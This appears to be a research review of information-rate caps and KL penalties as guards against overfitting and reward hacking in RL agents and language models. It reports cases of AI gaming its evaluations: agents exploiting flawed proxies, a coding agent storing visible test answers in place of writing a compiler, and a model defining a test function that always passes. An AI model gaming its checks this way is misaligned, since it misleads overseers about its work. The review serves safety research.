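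Over four million rounds, the agent lost less reward than a set of 100 separate learners, one per observation, in every version except the hardest, where it did almost as well. It also learned for itself how much of the observation to use. Its policy rate settled near what each version required, and fell to zero when one action was best for every observation.

The guarantee took many more rounds to become useful than the algorithm did. In the simplest version, it gave meaningful values only after a million rounds, or about 500 samples for each combination of observation and action. It took four million rounds to give meaningful values in every version. The rewards were also ideal for a cap, because each payout was drawn independently and the chances of a payout were exactly what the designer wanted the agent to learn.

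### Why a fixed reference does better against shared noise

Agents can also overfit partway through training. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent estimates how good each action is in each situation. It updates an estimate using the reward it just received plus the highest estimate for any action in the next situation. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, which economists call the winner's curse, and each update passes the excess on to earlier situations.

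Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, reduced this bias by penalising the agent for departing from a fixed random policy. The penalty starts strong and weakens as data accumulate, controlled by a parameter β that is higher when the penalty is weaker. An agent that always takes the best-looking action overestimates future rewards, and one that follows the random policy underestimates them, so some β in between must give no bias. Finding it exactly would require the true values, so the researchers instead increased β in proportion to the number of steps, at a rate they tuned in short trial runs.

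They also point out that noise does the most harm when one action's advantage over the others is about as large as the noise. If the advantage is much larger, the agent will find the better action anyway, and if it is tiny, choosing the wrong action loses little reward.

A fixed reference protects against the shared errors in the table above in a way that a rate penalty can't. With a uniform reference, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × estimated reward). If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, the average overstatement is exactly β × (1 − c), where c is the average chance that two independent draws from the policy give the same action. With ten equally good actions and β at 0.1, this is 0.09. An agent with a rate penalty at the same β would always take the highest-scoring action and overstate its reward by an average of 1.54, because always taking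 the same action incurs no penalty.

The protection makes the agent slow to respond to real differences between actions. At β = 0.1, if an action is truly better by 1, its odds of being chosen rise by only 11%. This is why Fox and colleagues gradually remove the penalty, but the final policy then has no limit on its information.

Russo and Zou tried the same randomized exponential rule on a data analysis problem. They simulated 101,000 estimates, of which 1,000 had a real signal, and used the rule with β = 2 to select 100 of them. This produced less bias than taking the top 100. When the signal was strong, almost all the estimates selected by either method had a real signal. At intermediate strengths, the exponential rule selected fewer of these than taking the top 100 did, so the reduction in bias came with some loss of accuracy.

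### Experiments in changed environments

Most experiments on policy rate and generalisation change the environment but keep the reward correct. They test whether a capped agent's behaviour carries over to a new situation. This is related to overfitting, but it doesn't show whether the cap stops an agent from fitting mistakes in its reward.

Wu and Sims trained their MI-SARSA agent in two small grid worlds, one where it has to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes and one where it has to walk along the edge of a cliff. They made 20 versions of each world, a standard map and 19 random variants that moved the holes or added three deadly monsters. The agent spent 100 episodes on each version before moving to the next. They tried 51 penalty weights between 0 and 5, with 50 runs for each.

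Fragility was measured by comparing the average return over the first 20 episodes on a new map with the average over the last 20 on the old one. Performance fell sharply at each switch when the penalty was weak, and the fall shrank towards zero with stronger penalties. But in both worlds, the return over the last 20 episodes on each map declined steadily as the penalty grew.

A smaller fall in performance is weak evidence of robustness when the agent starts from a lower level, since an agent that had learned nothing would show no fall at all. Wu and Sims recognise part of this problem. At the strongest penalties, performance sometimes rose when the map changed, which they attribute to slow learning. The agent was still improving when its 100 episodes ran out, so its early attempts on the new map beat its late attempts on the old one.

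Earlier work by Malloy and colleagues had reported a clearer benefit. They compared an agent with a penalty on policy rate, one with an entropy bonus, and one whose rate penalty faded during training. Their first task was a chain of five states. In each state the agent chose a number between 0 and 1, and the closer it was to a hidden target, the more likely the agent was to move on. The researchers drew the targets from a distribution centred near 0.29 and replaced them every 50,000 steps, for a million steps in total.

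The agent with the constant penalty did worse than the other two immediately after the targets changed, then overtook both. Its marginal policy had apparently learned where targets tend to lie, which gave it a good place to start searching. In the grid worlds, by contrast, a stronger penalty softened the effect of the change but reduced the final return. Malloy and colleagues designed the chain to bring out the differences between the methods, so the result shows that a rate penalty can speed up relearning, but not how often it will.

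They also trained simulated robots to balance a double pendulum and to walk on four legs, then changed friction, mass, applied force and gravity by at most 5% in a mild test and by 5% to 10% in a harder one. The agent with the rate penalty kept most of its performance, while the other two deteriorated significantly. Its advantage was clearer for walking. The samples were small, with 20 agents for the pendulum and 8 for the walker.

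A direct test would train agents on a reward with known errors and score them on the true reward. The next section covers tests of this kind that researchers have run on agents weakened in other ways.

### Does limited human feedback limit learning?

The people who provide the reward can also be the source of the information limit. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models feedback as a two-stage channel in which a person turns what they want into a judgement, then turns that judgement into a rating or comment. Each stage can pass a limited amount of information, and the lower limit sets the channel's capacity, C. Cao argues that C determines both a lower and an upper bound on the trained model's error.

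The floor applies when there are M equally likely things a person might want, each calling for a different response. If a response is simply right or wrong, then

error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M

with C in bits. Suppose there are 1,024 possibilities, which takes 10 bits to specify. With feedback that carries 4 bits, any learner must be wrong at least half the time. With 8 bits, it must be wrong at least 10% of the time.

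Cao concludes that adding more labels can't lower this floor. That is true in Cao's model because each case has its own target and the learner gets only one piece of feedback about it. But the conclusion doesn't extend to preferences that stay the same from one case to the next. Three separate 4-bit messages about the same 10-bit preference could convey all of it, which would eliminate the floor. Much of what developers want to teach an AI, such as not lying to users, is stable in this way.

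The ceiling is less informative. It limits the true error to the error on the training data plus a term that depends on how much the learner absorbed:

√( [KL + ln(1/δ)] / 2m )

where m is the number of feedback items and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The KL term compares what the model learned with a prior fixed in advance. Cao shows that its average is at most m × C plus three other terms. The first part therefore contributes C/2 under the square root however large m is, so more data can't shrink it. For a capacity of 4 bits, or 2.77 nats, that part alone gives 1.18, which is above the largest possible error of 1. The ceiling also rises with capacity, so it allows more error when people give more informative feedback.

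The two bounds apply to the same error only under special conditions, including training data drawn from the artificial set of equally likely targets. One of the three other terms, ρ, is the information the learner absorbs from the data beyond what people actually want. Overfitting to noise would appear in ρ, which Cao assumes is limited. Cao suggests keeping ρ small by, for example, adding noise to training or stopping early, and acknowledges that capacity may not be the main influence on the ceiling if ρ is large.

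A simple case shows why the assumption matters. Suppose someone labels 10,000 prompts yes or no by tossing a coin for each one. The labels carry no information about what anyone wants, so C is zero, yet a model could memorise all 10,000 bits. Cao's capacity limit doesn't prevent this, but a rate cap partly would, because the errors vary randomly from prompt to prompt. A policy limited to 0.1 bits per prompt could match only about 68% of the labels. The rate cap wouldn't help if the person had tossed the coin once and used the result for every prompt, because a policy with a rate of zero could then match every label.

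## What happens to reward hacking when agents are weakened?

No published experiment appears to have directly tested a rate cap against reward hacking. Researchers have weakened agents in other ways, using smaller models, coarser actions, noisier observations or penalties for deviating from a reference policy. Weaker agents tend to hack less when the highest proxy reward comes from something the designer doesn't want. But they often fall further short of what the designer wanted when doing the task as intended would earn full reward but is difficult.

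Wu and Sims come closest to a direct test because they penalise the policy rate itself, but the rewards in their grid worlds are correct. As the penalty grew, their agents behaved almost the same way across most of the grid, but they still adjusted their behaviour near the goal, near the holes and on the narrow path above the cliff, where one wrong step loses 100 points. If the reward were flawed, the agents would probably also keep using information for any exploit that earned a large reward. *Robust Predictable Control* compares policies that use 0.3 and 3.0 bits, but it tests them against disturbances to the observations and the environment, not against a wrong reward.

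### Smaller models, coarser actions and noisier observations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made the first systematic study of how hacking changes with an agent's abilities. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulations. In one, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. In the others, the agent sets COVID restrictions for a city, doses insulin for a diabetic patient, or flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The main experiment varied the number of parameters in the agent's neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the simulation:

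| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | – |
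| COVID | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of the patient's costs | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of them it fell abruptly once the model passed a certain size. When the proxy was average speed, small models let their cars merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the traffic already there. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp, so the people on the ramp never got to work. Average speed still rose because the cars on the highway far outnumbered those waiting to join it.

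The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, often strongly, including some where the agent hacked the proxy, so bad proxies were not the only cause of the hacking. Whether one of the five failures counts as a failure depends on whose interests define the true reward. In the insulin simulation, larger models reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the patient's total costs rose. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator but treated the emphasis on cost as the flaw.

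Model size does not determine policy rate, because a small network can give a different action for every observation and a large one can learn to give the same action for all of them. Two further experiments by Pan and colleagues come closer to a rate cap.

In the traffic simulation, each car's acceleration was rounded to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. Agents with finer control earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. Rounding limits the policy rate because the rate, in bits per decision, can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible actions. If acceleration ran from −1 to 1, steps of 0.5 would allow five actions and a rate of at most 2.32 bits, while steps of 0.1 would allow 21 actions and up to 4.39 bits.

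But rounding limits which actions the agent can take, whereas a rate cap limits how much its actions depend on what it sees. A capped agent could still use a very precise acceleration if it used the same one everywhere. Stopping on the ramp takes almost no information, while merging requires the car to respond to the vehicles around it. A tight rate cap could therefore make the car more likely to block the ramp, even though agents with coarser actions got higher true reward in this experiment.

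In the COVID simulation, the researchers varied the share of the population that the city tested at random. More testing let the agent observe the epidemic more accurately. The agent then earned a similar proxy reward and only slightly less true reward, so noisier observations helped only slightly, if at all.

A limit on information ought to prevent this kind of exploit. The large models tightened restrictions before hospitals showed signs of trouble, which kept both infections and restrictions low but would have been politically damaging. To do that, an agent has to detect the outbreak early. Noisy tests limit what the agent knows about the epidemic, but its actions can still follow the test results closely, so an agent that reacts to every random fluctuation in poor data can have a high policy rate. The agent also had only three actions each day (raise, lower or keep the current restrictions),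 so its policy rate could never exceed 1.58 bits per decision, and a large model still found the exploit within that limit.

In Riverraid, stronger agents did better. The proxy rewarded the agent for surviving longer and shooting less, while the true reward was the game score. Larger models usually steered better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, even though they shot less. Some agents instead found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on, which earned a high proxy reward. A rate cap would hardly discourage this exploit, since the agent has little to respond to when the plane isn't moving.

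An agent can be weaker because its model is smaller or because it was trained for less time, and the two had different effects with the other Riverraid proxy. True reward didn't fall as models grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer, true reward rose at first and then declined.

### When weaker agents fall further short

Recent evidence from coding agents points in the opposite direction from most of these results. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 programs from scratch, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set tested the same features in combination, as real users would use them. A correct program should pass both sets, so the paper measured reward hacking as the score on the visible tests minus the score on the hidden tests.

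Nearly all the models scored close to perfect on the visible tests. Models with better general knowledge scored higher on the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller, though even the strongest had some gap. The gap also grew with the size of the task. Among the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of a reference program.

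Much of this gap comes from failure rather than cheating. When every visible score is close to 100%, the gap is roughly the share of hidden tests that a program fails, and weaker models naturally fail more of them. The researchers inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits. More often, an agent had written features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped results couldn't handle columns from a joined table.

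One agent was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure around the agent discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

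This example helps reconcile the two studies. In *SpecBench*, an honest program can earn full marks, so an agent that can write one gains nothing by cheating. In the traffic simulation, blocking the ramp raises average speed more than any considerate way of merging, so a better optimiser is more likely to block it. The Riverraid proxy with the shooting penalty is closer to *SpecBench*, because good flying raised both the proxy and the game score.

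The effect on reward hacking also depends on whether a change affects the agent's ability or the pressure on it to raise its score. *SpecBench* found that giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often became worse. A weaker model is less able to do the task honestly, while a shorter search puts less pressure on the proxy. A rate cap could do either, because it removes distinctions the agent needs for honest work as well as those it needs for exploits.

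The *SpecBench* experiments did not limit the policy rate, and measuring it on the visible tests would not have exposed the cheat in the compiler example. A finished program is a policy that maps inputs to outputs. On the visible tests, a real compiler and a complete table of answers would behave identically and so have the same rate, because they differ only on programs that the agent never saw.

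### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how true reward changes as a language model's KL divergence from its reference policy grows. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained smaller reward models on its judgements as proxies.

The researchers optimised against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b as constants fitted to the data, the gain in true reward followed these curves:

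- best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

With both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, true reward rises to a peak and then falls as divergence increases. According to the formulas, best-of-n sampling loses its whole gain at four times the divergence of the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Limiting divergence to a level below the peak would prevent the decline, but the proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so it can't be used to locate it.

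In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a KL penalty didn't increase the true reward available at a given divergence. It worked much like stopping training early, although they warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. Using a smaller policy model didn't help much either. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but true reward peaked at a similar divergence for both models, and the gaps between proxy and true reward were similar.

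*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) argues mathematically that, for best-of-n sampling and some related methods, true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once as selection becomes stronger. It can rise and then fall, but it can also fall and then rise, in which case a tight limit may be worse than none.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too general. If average true reward rises, falls and rises again as the proxy score increases, best-of-n sampling can produce a curve with two turning points. The theorem does hold for best-of-n sampling when average true reward changes direction only once as the proxy score increases. Their method for finding the best stopping point needs true-reward scores as well as proxy scores, so it can't replace checking some responses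 by hand.

Later experiments support the view that KL penalties prevent disasters more reliably than they produce improvements. Besides insulin dosing, Laidlaw and colleagues tested four tasks, with these true rewards (higher is better):

| Task | No penalty | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −0.93 |
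| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −2.65 |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | Not tested |

The penalty prevented a collapse in every task. In traffic, training with the penalty also improved on the base policy about 70% as much as training on the true reward did, but in the pandemic simulation it improved less than 1% as much. These figures use the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, so a designer who couldn't measure true reward might do worse.

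One weakness of these penalties is that exploits don't always involve a large average change in behaviour. Pan and colleagues tried to detect hacking by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. They scored detectors by how often they rated a randomly chosen hacking agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. A detector using the average difference in actions scored 53% for the traffic agents trained on average speed and 45% for the COVID agents that ignored political cost.

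A related detector scored 60% on the COVID agents when it used the average difference over an episode, but 88% when it used the spread between the largest and smallest differences. The test covered only 13 agents, but the result fits the earlier finding that an average can hide occasional large departures.

### A coding exploit that a KL penalty suppressed

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested KL penalties on a coding exploit. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to solve programming problems. The grader called `run_tests()`, and the model could supply its own version of that function. If that version ran without an error, the model received the same maximum reward as for a correct solution.

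All training took place under a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each problem, that described the model as an expert programmer. The researchers counted a response as hacking if it defined a test function that always passed and gave a wrong solution. They compared ordinary training with two kinds of KL penalty:

| Model | Accuracy with the training prompt | Hacking with the training prompt | Accuracy with no system prompt | Hacking with no system prompt |
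|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 0% | 43.3% | 0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% | 43.3% | 41.8% |
| KL penalty with the training prompt | 40.7% | 0% | 42.0% | 0% |
| KL penalty only with no system prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% | 45.1% | 0% |

Without a penalty, the model hacked in about half of its responses, even when the prompt told it not to (53.6%). The ordinary KL penalty eliminated the hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's under all four prompts tested. A penalty applied only when there was no system prompt was almost as effective against hacking and seemed to preserve more of the gain in accuracy. The difference in hacking is clear, but the difference in accuracy is less certain because it varied considerably between training runs.

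A rate cap might well have failed here, because the model can add the same empty test function to every answer. The KL penalty worked because the starting model almost never wrote such a function. The researchers suggest that their more selective penalty prevents hacking by making the exploit less likely to appear during training, so reinforcement learning has fewer chances to reward it. If so, the absence of hacking may be partly due to the experiment's length of 200 updates, because longer training would give the model more chances to find the exploit.

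*The Persona Hierarchy Model* includes another experiment that shows how differently a KL penalty and a rate cap can behave. The researchers deliberately trained Qwen3-4B to hack under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Without a penalty, it hacked 69.0% of the time with that prompt and 69.5% with other prompts. With a KL penalty for changing its behaviour when there was no system prompt, it hacked 74.2% of the time with the training prompt but only 10.7% with others.

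The penalty therefore reduced hacking overall by making it depend more on the prompt. If the training prompt appeared half the time, its presence or absence would give almost no information about whether the first model hacked, but 0.33 bits about whether the second did. A rate penalty would push the model towards hacking equally often under every prompt.

### Do hacked responses depend more on the prompt, or less?

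The case for a rate cap would be stronger if agents used more information about their observations when they hacked. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found signs that language models trained on human preferences use less when they hack. "Energy loss", the drop in the total size of a model's internal signals across its final layer, rose during training and was highest in responses that GPT-4 identified as hacking.

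Responses with excessive energy loss were also less closely tied to the prompt, as measured by comparing how predictable each response was with and without the preceding conversation. This measure resembles the information term in a rate penalty, which compares an action's probability given one observation with its probability overall. If hacked responses score lower on it, a rate penalty would penalise them less than honest ones.

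Miao and colleagues also offer a theorem linking energy loss to mutual information, but it doesn't explain the pattern well. The theorem's upper limit on mutual information depends on how much energy loss varies between prompts, so an equal increase on every prompt would leave the limit unchanged. The measurements are better evidence, although they depend on which responses GPT-4 labelled as hacking. GPT-4 used a list of common hacking behaviours, and the paper's own examples are repetitive or overcautious responses. Such a list could easily miss exploits tailored to particular users, such as the therapy chatbot's, which depend on the prompt more than honest responses do.

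*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) measured dependence on the prompt more directly, in agents that write out their reasoning before they act. For each piece of reasoning, it calculated the probability the model would assign to that reasoning after each prompt in a batch, then checked whether the prompt that had produced it gave the highest probability. If the reasoning ignored the prompt, the right prompt would rank first only by chance, or 1.6% of the time with 64 prompts. The reasoning can't carry more information about the prompt than the policy rate of the whole response, so capping the rate would limit that information too.

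During training, many agents drifted towards stock reasoning that varied between attempts but had little to do with the problem. Their dependence on the prompt fell before their performance did. Across training runs, greater dependence on the prompt correlated with better performance (rank correlation 0.39), while more randomness correlated with slightly worse performance. These tasks had no deliberately flawed reward, and a correlation doesn't show what capping information would do. But the agents used too little information about the prompt, and a rate penalty would tend to make that worse.

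Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty. This had a much larger effect on how random the reasoning was than on how much it depended on the prompt, so a developer can't assume that a stronger KL penalty will lower the policy rate.

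## Why does the cap lose its grip on large models?

A rate cap works best on an agent with few observations and few actions, like the doctor with four drugs. In a large language model, it limits the response but not the computation that produces it. Useful work also needs far more bits than the guarantees allow, and even a small allowance per token adds up over a long response. Nobody can calculate the rate exactly either, but that problem is the easiest to work around, because a penalty based on a rough estimate can still shape training.

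### A long document and a yes-or-no answer

Suppose a model reads a 300-page contract and answers yes or no to whether it is safe to sign. With only two possible answers, the policy rate can't exceed 1 bit, however long the contract is. But the cap doesn't limit the reasoning the model may need to answer well, such as tracing definitions through dozens of clauses, working out what the other party intends and weighing the risks.

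The data-processing inequality describes the relationship. Let T be the model's internal state after reading, and suppose the answer depends on the contract only through T. Then

I(S;A) ≤ I(S;T)

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese et al., 2026) gives the general form, which covers any chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before it. Processing can't create information about the contract, so a limit on the information in the internal state would also limit the policy rate. But limiting the policy rate doesn't limit the information in the internal state, because processing can lose information. For example, a model that always answers no has a rate of zero, even if its internal state records every word of the contract.

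Language models do seem to retain every word of a prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely leave a standard language model in different internal states at the last token. The distance between the two states is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is zero either for all weights or only on a set so thin that random starting weights have no chance of landing in it. For any two different prompts, they construct weights that make the states differ, which rules out the first possibility, and then show that ordinary training can't move the weights into the thin set. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of real prompts and found no pair with the same last-token state.

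They could also recover the prompt from the internal states. Their algorithm works through the prompt one token at a time, trying candidates until one reproduces the recorded state at that position. It recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from Mistral-7B, even with the model's weights rounded to 4 bits. The model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a ten-token prompt can carry up to 150 bits, compared with 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer. The algorithm needs the state at every position. In principle the last state is enough, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for using it alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also uses the states at all positions, and it too treats the remaining difficulty as computing the answer efficiently, since only one prompt fits the states.

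If a model's internal state identifies the prompt, the model can use any detail of the prompt, though it may not use them all. A rate cap doesn't remove those details. One model might judge the contract on its merits, while another guesses from the wording of the question which answer its grader would prefer. Both have a rate of at most 1 bit, so the cap treats them alike. Keeping the information out of the internal state would require a bottleneck inside the model, which is a different method.

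### A million questions

The range bound on extra error is M × √(I/2), where M is the range of possible errors. Once the policy rate passes about 2.9 bits, the bound exceeds M and no longer rules anything out. Ordinary tasks often need a higher rate than that. A model that has to give a different answer to each of a million equally likely questions needs log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits.

A sharper formula exists for high rates. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which replaces √(I/2) with √(1 − exp(−I)). This is always below 1, so it always excludes something. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), it gives the tighter limit above 1.594 nats, or 2.3 bits. The table compares the two formulas with the exact limit for a model that gives each of several equally likely questions its own answer. All limits are fractions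 of M:

| Number of questions | Policy rate | Limit from √(I/2) | Limit from Bretagnolle-Huber | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 5 bits | None | 0.984 | 0.969 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | None | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 bits | None | 0.9999995 | 0.999999 |

For a million questions, the sharper formula excludes only the top 0.00005% of the range. A better inequality would not help, because the exact limit is almost as high. The guarantee compares the model with its own marginal policy, which gives the same million answers at random and is right one time in a million. A model that answers every question correctly behaves so differently from that policy that we can infer very little about the error of one from the error of the other.

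Tightening the cap restores the guarantee but makes the model useless. Keeping the extra error below 10% of M requires a rate below 0.029 bits. By the rate-distortion formula for equally likely symbols, a model with that rate could answer at most 0.3% of the million questions correctly. Even at 2.9 bits, where the range bound no longer rules anything out, it could answer only about 18%.

Real questions are not equally common. Suppose one question accounts for 90% of the traffic and a million others share the rest. Answering them all correctly takes only 2.5 bits, and the Bretagnolle-Huber limit is 0.90 × M. The exact limit is 0.19 × M, because the marginal policy already gives the right answer to the common question most of the time. The policy rate therefore greatly overstates how far the model has moved from its marginal policy, and a designer who could calculate that distance directly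 would get a much better guarantee.

### Small allowances add up

Even a cap of 0.1 bits per token allows 100 bits over a response of 1,000 tokens, which is enough to pick one response out of about 10³⁰. Keeping the whole response within 2.9 bits would require a cap of 0.0029 bits per token.

The behaviour a per-token cap penalises also depends on the comparison it uses. The 100-bit total counts the information each token adds about the prompt, given the tokens before it. Wu and Sims's MI-SARSA algorithm instead compares each action with how often the agent takes that action overall, which is simple when the actions are four moves on a grid.

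That comparison would give strange results if applied to tokens. Suppose a model recites the same 1,000-token poem in reply to every prompt, and no token in the poem repeats. The response carries no information about the prompt, so its policy rate is zero. But each token makes up a thousandth of the model's output, and the model is certain to produce it at its position, so the comparison with overall frequencies gives about 10 bits per token. Such a penalty would discourage the model from writing sentences, while a model that repeated a single token forever would incur no penalty.

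An agent's memory creates a further difficulty because Leibfried and Grau-Moya, like most researchers in this area, apply the constraint to each time step. For example, a light might turn red or green at random every second, while an agent presses the button matching the previous second's colour. If the observation includes only the current light, the agent's policy rate is zero, even though it copies every colour one second late. The observation therefore has to include the agent's memory. Wang and colleagues do this by measuring dependence on a context that includes the system prompt and all earlier observations, actions and reasoning.

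Including the memory makes the count correct, but a cap on each step still lets information build up. An agent capped at 1 bit per step could read 1,000 emails, write a yes-or-no note after each, and then base one final decision on all the notes. The notes could hold 1,000 bits about the emails without any step exceeding the cap. A cap on the whole episode would prevent this, but it would have to be large enough for the honest work the agent does over a thousand steps.

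### Bounds on a rate that nobody can compute

Blahut-Arimoto iteration is impractical for language models because its policy update divides by a sum over every possible action. If an action is a 100-token response and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, that sum has more than 10⁴⁵⁰ terms. The marginal update also needs a sum over every possible prompt.

Estimating the rate of a finished model is easier. The probability of a response given a prompt, π(a|s), is the product of the model's token probabilities. The missing quantity is p(a), the probability of the response averaged over all prompts. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, describe how to work around it. A developer can replace p(a) with any distribution q(a) that is easy to calculate, such as a second language model trained on the responses without their prompts. As with any reference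 that ignores the observation, this gives an upper bound:

I(S;A) ≤ average of log[ π(a|s) / q(a) ]

The closer q is to the true marginal, the tighter the bound.

Another approach needs no second model. The developer samples K prompts with one response each and calculates how probable each response would be under every prompt in the batch. Two estimates follow:

- For a lower bound, divide each response's probability under its own prompt by its average probability under all K prompts, then average the logarithms.
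- For an upper bound, do the same but leave the response's own prompt out of the average in the denominator.

The lower bound can never exceed log K, where K is the number of questions in the batch, because an answer's average probability across the batch is at least 1/K of its probability under its own question. Suppose the model that answers a million questions is nearly certain of each answer, and would give that answer to any other question with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A batch of 64 questions then gives a lower bound of 6 bits and an upper bound of about 100 bits, when the true rate is 20 bits. Poole and colleagues also found that this upper bound has a large bias and variance when the batch is too small. Raising the lower bound to 20 bits would require a batch of at least a million questions, and scoring every answer under every question would take a trillion calculations.

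To show that a model satisfies a cap, a developer needs an upper bound. An upper bound of 9 bits would show that a model meets a 10-bit cap, but a lower bound of 6 would not, because the true rate could be 6 or 600. Lower bounds are better suited to showing that information is present. Wang and colleagues want to know whether an agent's reasoning has stopped depending on the prompt, and their estimate for whole sequences has the same form as the lower bound above. With 64 prompts it can't exceed 6 bits, but that is enough to detect a fall towards zero.

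A lower bound could also help an outside auditor prove that a model exceeds its cap, but McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, showed that this becomes impractical at high rates. They consider any method that takes N samples and gives a valid lower bound at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. At least 96% of the time, its answer will be no more than

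2 ln N + 5 nats

The argument resembles the birthday problem. Suppose N samples contain no repeats. The variable might have astronomically many possible values, or only a large multiple of N² equally likely ones, because N samples from that many would also rarely include a repeat. The samples would look the same in both cases, so a safe lower bound on entropy has to allow for the smaller number of values, where the entropy is about 2 ln N plus a constant. Since mutual information can't exceed entropy, the same limit applies to lower bounds on mutual information. A million samples can establish a lower bound of at most 47 bits, and establishing one of 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

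The theorem does not restrict a developer who calculates an upper bound from the model's own probabilities. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating how unpredictable the responses are without the prompts, then subtracting an estimate of how unpredictable they are with the prompts. Both estimates tend to be too high, so the difference is generally neither an upper nor a lower bound. For a language model's own responses, the developer can calculate the second quantity from the model's actual probabilities, and the difference then becomes the upper bound with q.

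Any such measurement applies only to the prompts used to make it. The doctor who gave an opioid to one patient in a thousand had a policy rate of 0.011 bits. If half of all patients were like that one, the same behaviour would have a rate of 1 bit, nearly ninety times as high.

### Information inside a deterministic network

Measuring the information in a model's internal state instead gives a meaningless number in most networks, unless the developer adds an assumption about noise. *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) points out that if the input varies continuously and the network adds no noise, the mutual information between the input and the internal state is generally infinite, because the internal state can encode the input to ever more decimal places. When the inputs are discrete, as with text, the information in a typical network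 equals the entropy of the inputs, whatever the weights. *InfoQ* (2025), a paper on rounding the numbers inside neural networks to save memory, gives the infinite value as a reason to use a substitute measure.

Earlier researchers had obtained finite values by sorting each internal signal into bins. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated one of these measurements on a network with 4,096 equally likely inputs. The true information was 12 bits throughout training, but the estimates rose and fell in ways that depended on bin size, and approached 12 bits only when the bins were small. Saxe and colleagues showed why with a single artificial neuron whose output lies between −1 and 1. As its weight grows, the binned information first rises, then falls towards 1 bit because nearly all outputs end up in the two outermost bins.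 They also describe networks that compute the same function but get different values from this kind of measure. One model could therefore exceed a cap on the measured information while another that always behaves identically stays under it.

Adding real noise to a network makes the quantity finite, but its value then depends on the amount of noise. For a normally distributed signal with normally distributed noise, the information is ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance). If the signal has a standard deviation of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 3.3 bits, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 gives 10 bits.

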